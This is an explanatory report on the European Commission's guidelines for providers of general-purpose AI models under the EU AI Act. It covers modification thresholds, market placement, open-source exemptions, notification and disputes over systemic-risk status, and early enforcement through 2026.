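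The Joint Research Centre's expert pool had looked into how regulators might measure such changes. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing the model before and after modification in the same four areas of ability that the pool used to measure generality. The regulator would then add up the changes in the scores, counting rises and falls alike. If one score rose by 0.5, another fell by 0.3 and the rest stayed the same, the total change would be 0.8. A large enough total would suggest a new model, though the study leaves the cut-off to policymakers.

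Pacchiardi and colleagues also considered compute as an easier substitute for testing. They concluded that researchers would first have to establish how well compute predicts changes in behaviour, separately for each common method of modification. Some fine-tuning methods achieve more than others with the same compute, and removing a skill from a model is much easier than adding one. They described how to run the necessary experiments but reported no results. The Commission drew on the pool's advice, but this study provides no evidence for a threshold of one third.

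The study also casts doubt on one of the Commission's justifications. The Commission argues that an original provider can't reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change systemic risk, which implies that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller ones. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique for limiting in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour, and doubt that anyone will develop one soon.

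Hacker and Holweg cite research on "emergent misalignment", in which a little fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour substantially and unexpectedly. They give the example of a company that fine-tunes a powerful model on hate speech, which might take very little compute but make the model much more dangerous.

They therefore propose a stricter test that combines compute with "consequence scanning", a structured check for new or greater risks. A modifier would become a provider if it exceeded the compute threshold or if the check revealed major risks. Data with a known serious bias might raise concern, but ordinary industrial data usually would not. This test would catch a larger number of dangerous modifications than a compute threshold alone, but companies would have to judge the risks themselves and would find it harder to predict whether the Commission would agree.

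In principle, the July guidelines already cover the hate-speech example if the change in systemic risk is significant. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* stresses that the one-third figure is only indicative and that the broader test takes priority. It also reports that organisations struggle to tell whether their modifications make them providers. The guidelines include a number for large modifications but no examples of small ones that would make an organisation a provider.

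Developers could also avoid rules that rely on compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists fine-tuning a smaller existing model and reusing parts of other models as two of the ways a developer could reach frontier capabilities while staying below a training-compute threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that no existing regime has an independent technical way to check the compute that companies report. This is a particular problem for the one-third test, which depends on two such figures, often from two different companies.

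## When is a model placed on the EU market, and what must its provider then do?

A developer takes on a provider's duties when its general-purpose model reaches the EU market, whether as a download, through a remote connection or inside a finished product. The April and July texts mostly agree on how this happens. The main difference is that, under the July text, a developer whose model enters the EU in another company's product can avoid the duties by clearly excluding EU use. The Commission also relaxed some conditions for the open-source exemptions and explained how a provider can dispute systemic-risk status. It has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026.

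### Ways of reaching the market

Under the Act, placing a model on the market means supplying it for the first time for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even if the model is free. The AI Office gave nine examples in April, and eight of them are also in the final text: a software library, an API, a public download, a physical copy, a cloud service, a copy on a customer's own servers, a chatbot on a website and a mobile app. A company that offers its model only through a chatbot is therefore still the model's provider.

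The July versions specify that the model must be available on the EU market. Orrick notes that the April examples did not specify this consistently. The change is small, since the Act's definition already refers to the EU market.

Both texts also agree on who the provider is in some simple arrangements. If one company commissions a model from another and releases it, the commissioning company is the provider. If a developer uploads its model to somebody else's repository, the provider is the developer, not the repository's host. For a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator.

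In April, the ninth example was a model built into the provider's own products or services. The European Commission now covers that case in a separate paragraph, and the ninth example is a model used for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A bank that trained its own general-purpose model and used it to help decide on loans would probably be a provider, even if no customer used the model directly.

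The new example comes from recital 97, which excludes purely internal uses from the duties if they are not essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights. The Commission infers that a model used internally is on the market if either condition fails. This doesn't quite follow, because the Act defines making a model available as supplying it, and a company that uses its own model arguably hasn't supplied it to anyone.

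Recital 97 also states that the relevant duties should always apply to models with systemic risk. But the July list has no example of a company that uses such a model only for its own research. According to Orrick, a Q&A published with the Code of Practice says the AI Office will clarify how the duties apply during development.

### Supply from outside the EU

Suppose a Canadian developer licenses a language model to a Brazilian firm and has never offered the model in the EU. The Brazilian firm builds it into a customer-service system and sells the system in Spain.

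Under the AI Office's April proposal, the Canadian developer would have been the provider of the model and the Brazilian firm only the provider of the system, wherever the developer had handed over the model. The developer would have had all of a model provider's duties because of its customer's sale, which the developer might not have known about.

Under the final guidelines, the model is placed on the EU market when the Brazilian firm starts selling its system in Spain. The Canadian developer is still the model's provider by default. But if the developer has excluded the model's distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including in systems intended for the EU, the Brazilian firm becomes the provider of both the model and the system.

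This is fairer to a developer that has deliberately stayed out of the EU, but the Brazilian firm would have to document how another company trained the model and summarise training data it may never have seen. Unless the developer agreed to help, the firm would probably have to choose another model. It might also be breaking the model's licence.

The European Commission doesn't explain what counts as a clear exclusion, for example whether a sentence in the licence is enough or the developer must also block access from the EU. It also doesn't offer this option to a developer that first supplies its model to another company on the EU market, and it treats that developer as the provider.

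The date of the sale can also matter, because providers of models placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have two extra years to comply. If the Brazilian firm received the model in June 2025 but first sold its system in Spain in October, the extension would seem not to apply, unless someone had placed the model on the EU market before the August cutoff.

### Open-source exemptions

A provider that qualifies for the open-source exemptions doesn't have to write technical documentation for the authorities, supply information to downstream providers or appoint an EU representative. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data because, as the European Commission explains, releasing a model openly doesn't necessarily reveal what data it was trained on or how the provider complied with copyright law. The exemptions don't apply to models with systemic risk.

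To qualify, a provider must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use. The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the provider must not charge for any of this. The Commission kept these basic conditions from April but changed several details:

| Issue | April | July |
|---|---|---|
| Checking users before they download | No restrictions on access | Allowed as a reasonable security measure, without unfair discrimination |
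| Banning dangerous uses | Not among the permitted licence conditions | Allowed if proportionate to a significant risk |
| Selling support and other services | Counts as charging for the model, except between microenterprises | Allowed if optional |
| Non-commercial licences and limits on user numbers | No specific examples | Expressly disqualified |
| Using personal data | Only for security, compatibility or interoperability | Only for security, with no commercial gain |

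The rule on paid services probably matters most to open-source companies, many of which earn money by selling such services. A developer can now give its model away, sell a premium version with extra tools, and keep the exemptions. It loses them if the model doesn't work without paid support, if only academics can use the model for free, or if the model is available only on the developer's own website and that site charges users or shows them advertising.

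The final guidelines are less clear about restrictions on dangerous uses. One paragraph permits no restrictions on use except those that ensure attribution and comparable terms for redistribution. Four paragraphs later, the Commission also accepts restrictions for safety. It presumably intends the second passage as an exception to the first, but developers have to work out for themselves which restrictions are proportionate.

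The final text is also more specific about what a provider must publish. Information about a model's use must cover at least its inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means for building it into a system.

### What open-source groups and rights holders asked for

On 10 April 2025, 12 days before the consultation opened, 31 members of the European Parliament wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, to complain that a few very large companies called their models open source while restricting how people could use them (letter available from the Open Source Initiative, *Mislabelling of Open Source AI and consequences for enforcement*, 2025). Their example was Meta, which prohibited the use of its Llama models to train other AI systems and required developers of highly successful products to negotiate a special licence. They asked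 the Commission to clarify that models with such restrictions were not open source under the Act.

The final guidelines largely do this. They disqualify licences that require further permission once a product passes a certain number of monthly users, which closely resembles one of the complaints in the letter. They don't mention bans on training other models, but the general rule against restrictions on use seems to cover them. The April wording would probably have excluded both kinds of licence too, so the change mainly made the rule clearer.

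The members of parliament also complained that companies withheld code and information about training data. They got less of what they wanted on this point, because a provider can qualify for the exemptions without publishing its training code or data, although it must still publish a summary of its training content.

The licence may not matter for Meta's largest models. Llama 3.1 405B is well above the compute threshold for systemic risk, so the exemptions probably don't apply to it.

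There is less public record of how other interested groups responded. Hugging Face, which runs a large online repository of AI models, lists a May 2025 response among its policy papers. Open Future's note on the consultation, *European Commission clarifies conditions for benefiting from exceptions*, highlights the April conditions for open-source models but is not a submission.

CEPIC, a rights-holder group that represents picture agencies, lists a submission on the guidelines alongside its comments on the Code of Practice and the template for training summaries. The list doesn't include what CEPIC asked for, so we can't tell from it whether the Commission accepted those requests.

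The final guidelines, published in July, are more detailed on copyright than the April working document in one respect. The working document listed the duties that open-source providers could avoid, but its section on the exemptions did not set out the ones that remained. The final guidelines specify that these providers must still find and respect rights holders' opt-outs from data mining. This is useful to rights holders, but it restates what the Act already required.

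### Notification of systemic risk

A provider may have to notify the Commission about a model before training is finished. Under both texts, providers should estimate training compute before the large pre-training run, because they have to plan and reserve computing capacity in advance. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. It must give the estimate to two significant digits and explain the calculation.

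In April, the AI Office asked providers to estimate only their pre-training compute, since they might not yet know how much they would use afterwards. The European Commission's July guidelines ask for the cumulative total. Suppose a developer plans to use 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and another 3 × 10^24 for fine-tuning and private synthetic data. Under the April approach, its first estimate would have been below the 10^25 threshold, and it would have had to keep monitoring its compute. Under the July guidelines, its estimate is 1.1 × 10^25, so it must notify the Commission at the start.

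This gives the Commission earlier warning, but the estimate is less certain because developers often decide how to refine a model after seeing the results of pre-training.

### Disputing systemic-risk status

The working document covered when to notify but not how to dispute the result. The final guidelines set out a procedure:

1. The provider submits its arguments with the notification. It has to show that the model doesn't match the most advanced models, for example with benchmark results or forecasts of them. The Commission also strongly advises it to include details such as the model's architecture, size and training data.
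2. The Commission considers whether these arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It looks at the model's capabilities and at how far its compute exceeds the threshold.
3. If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it sends the provider a draft decision first. The provider can respond and see its file.
4. If the Commission accepts them, the systemic-risk duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify it again if the relevant facts change substantially.

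The provider must meet the systemic-risk duties while it waits for a decision on its challenge, so it can't delay them by filing a weak one. It also can't argue that its safety measures have removed the risk, because the Commission treats such measures as a way of meeting the duties rather than as grounds for exemption.

Providers whose models are only slightly above 10^25 FLOP probably have the best prospects. The Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, and it expects that standard to rise. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP should therefore become easier to defend as the leading models improve, even if the threshold stays the same.

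The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The provider must then wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give reasons that have arisen since the decision. If a provider fails to notify the Commission of a model that meets the threshold, the Commission can still designate the model and fine the provider.

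### Older models

Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Neither text requires them to retrain a model or make it unlearn data if this is impossible, or if recovering information about the training data would be a disproportionate burden. They must disclose and justify any such gaps in their copyright policy and training summary.

The July approach to a model's lifecycle makes this extension more generous. Under the April proposal, a large enough update would have counted as a distinct model, which would presumably have had to comply at once if released after 2 August 2025. Now a provider could apparently keep improving a model released in July 2025 for two years and still use the later deadline, as long as it didn't start a new large pre-training run.

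For models released after 2 August 2025, the duties applied immediately, but the AI Office invited providers to tell it about any difficulties. Developers already training a model with systemic risk, or planning to, had two weeks from that date to notify the AI Office. Both texts say that companies releasing their first such model will receive particular consideration.

### What signing the Code changes

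If a provider signs the Code of Practice, the Commission will mainly check whether the provider follows it. A provider that doesn't sign must tell the AI Office what measures it has taken and explain why they are sufficient, for instance by comparing them with the Code. It may also receive more requests for information and access to its models. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* directs non-signatories to submit these reports through EU SEND, the secure platform that providers also use for notifications and incident reports.

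The Commission made two changes that prevent companies from benefiting too easily from the Code. A signatory that opts out of a chapter loses the Code's advantages for that subject. The AI Office suggested in April that commitments "made" under the Code might reduce a fine, but the final text refers to commitments "implemented".

Following harmonised standards can create a legal presumption that a provider complies with the Act, but following the Code doesn't. European standards bodies would develop these standards later, and the Commission describes the Code as a temporary tool until they exist.

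### The guidelines in use

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test models, order providers to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Enforcement against model providers began as planned. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), a separate law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for some high-risk systems until December 2027 and for others until August 2028.

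The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Virkkunen described them in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some went to developers of the most advanced models, but not to all providers, because the Commission had already been in close contact with several. The Commission wanted to know how these companies prevented people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they gave external evaluators and how they monitored models after release.

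The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they complied with EU copyright law. It contacted developers that had not published the required summary of training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one, then a fine if it still doesn't answer.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the requests rely on the guidelines. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expected companies to have already checked whether their models met the criteria for general-purpose AI and systemic risk. The Act contains the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk, but the 10^23 criterion for general-purpose AI exists only in the guidelines, so a company checking whether its model is general-purpose would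 naturally start with them. The Office also expected companies to have signed the Code or complied with its three chapters in another way, which matches the guidelines' approach to non-signatories.

Neither account mentions a company disputing that it is a provider, or a decision that applies the 10^23 or one-third criterion. The questions Virkkunen described concern duties in the Act itself, so they show that the Commission is enforcing the rules but don't test the Commission's definitions.

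The law around the guidelines has since changed. In *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, Rijo (2026) explains that the AI Omnibus gave the Commission exclusive supervision of AI systems built on a model from the same company or group, and of those in very large online platforms and search engines. In October 2026 the Commission consulted on procedural rules for these cases, including access to evidence and time limits for fines. These changes make the guidelines' short description of the AI Office's powers over AI systems out of date, but do not affect the definitions of a general-purpose model and its provider.

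The Commission does not appear to have amended the guidelines or opened a formal review of them by early December 2026.
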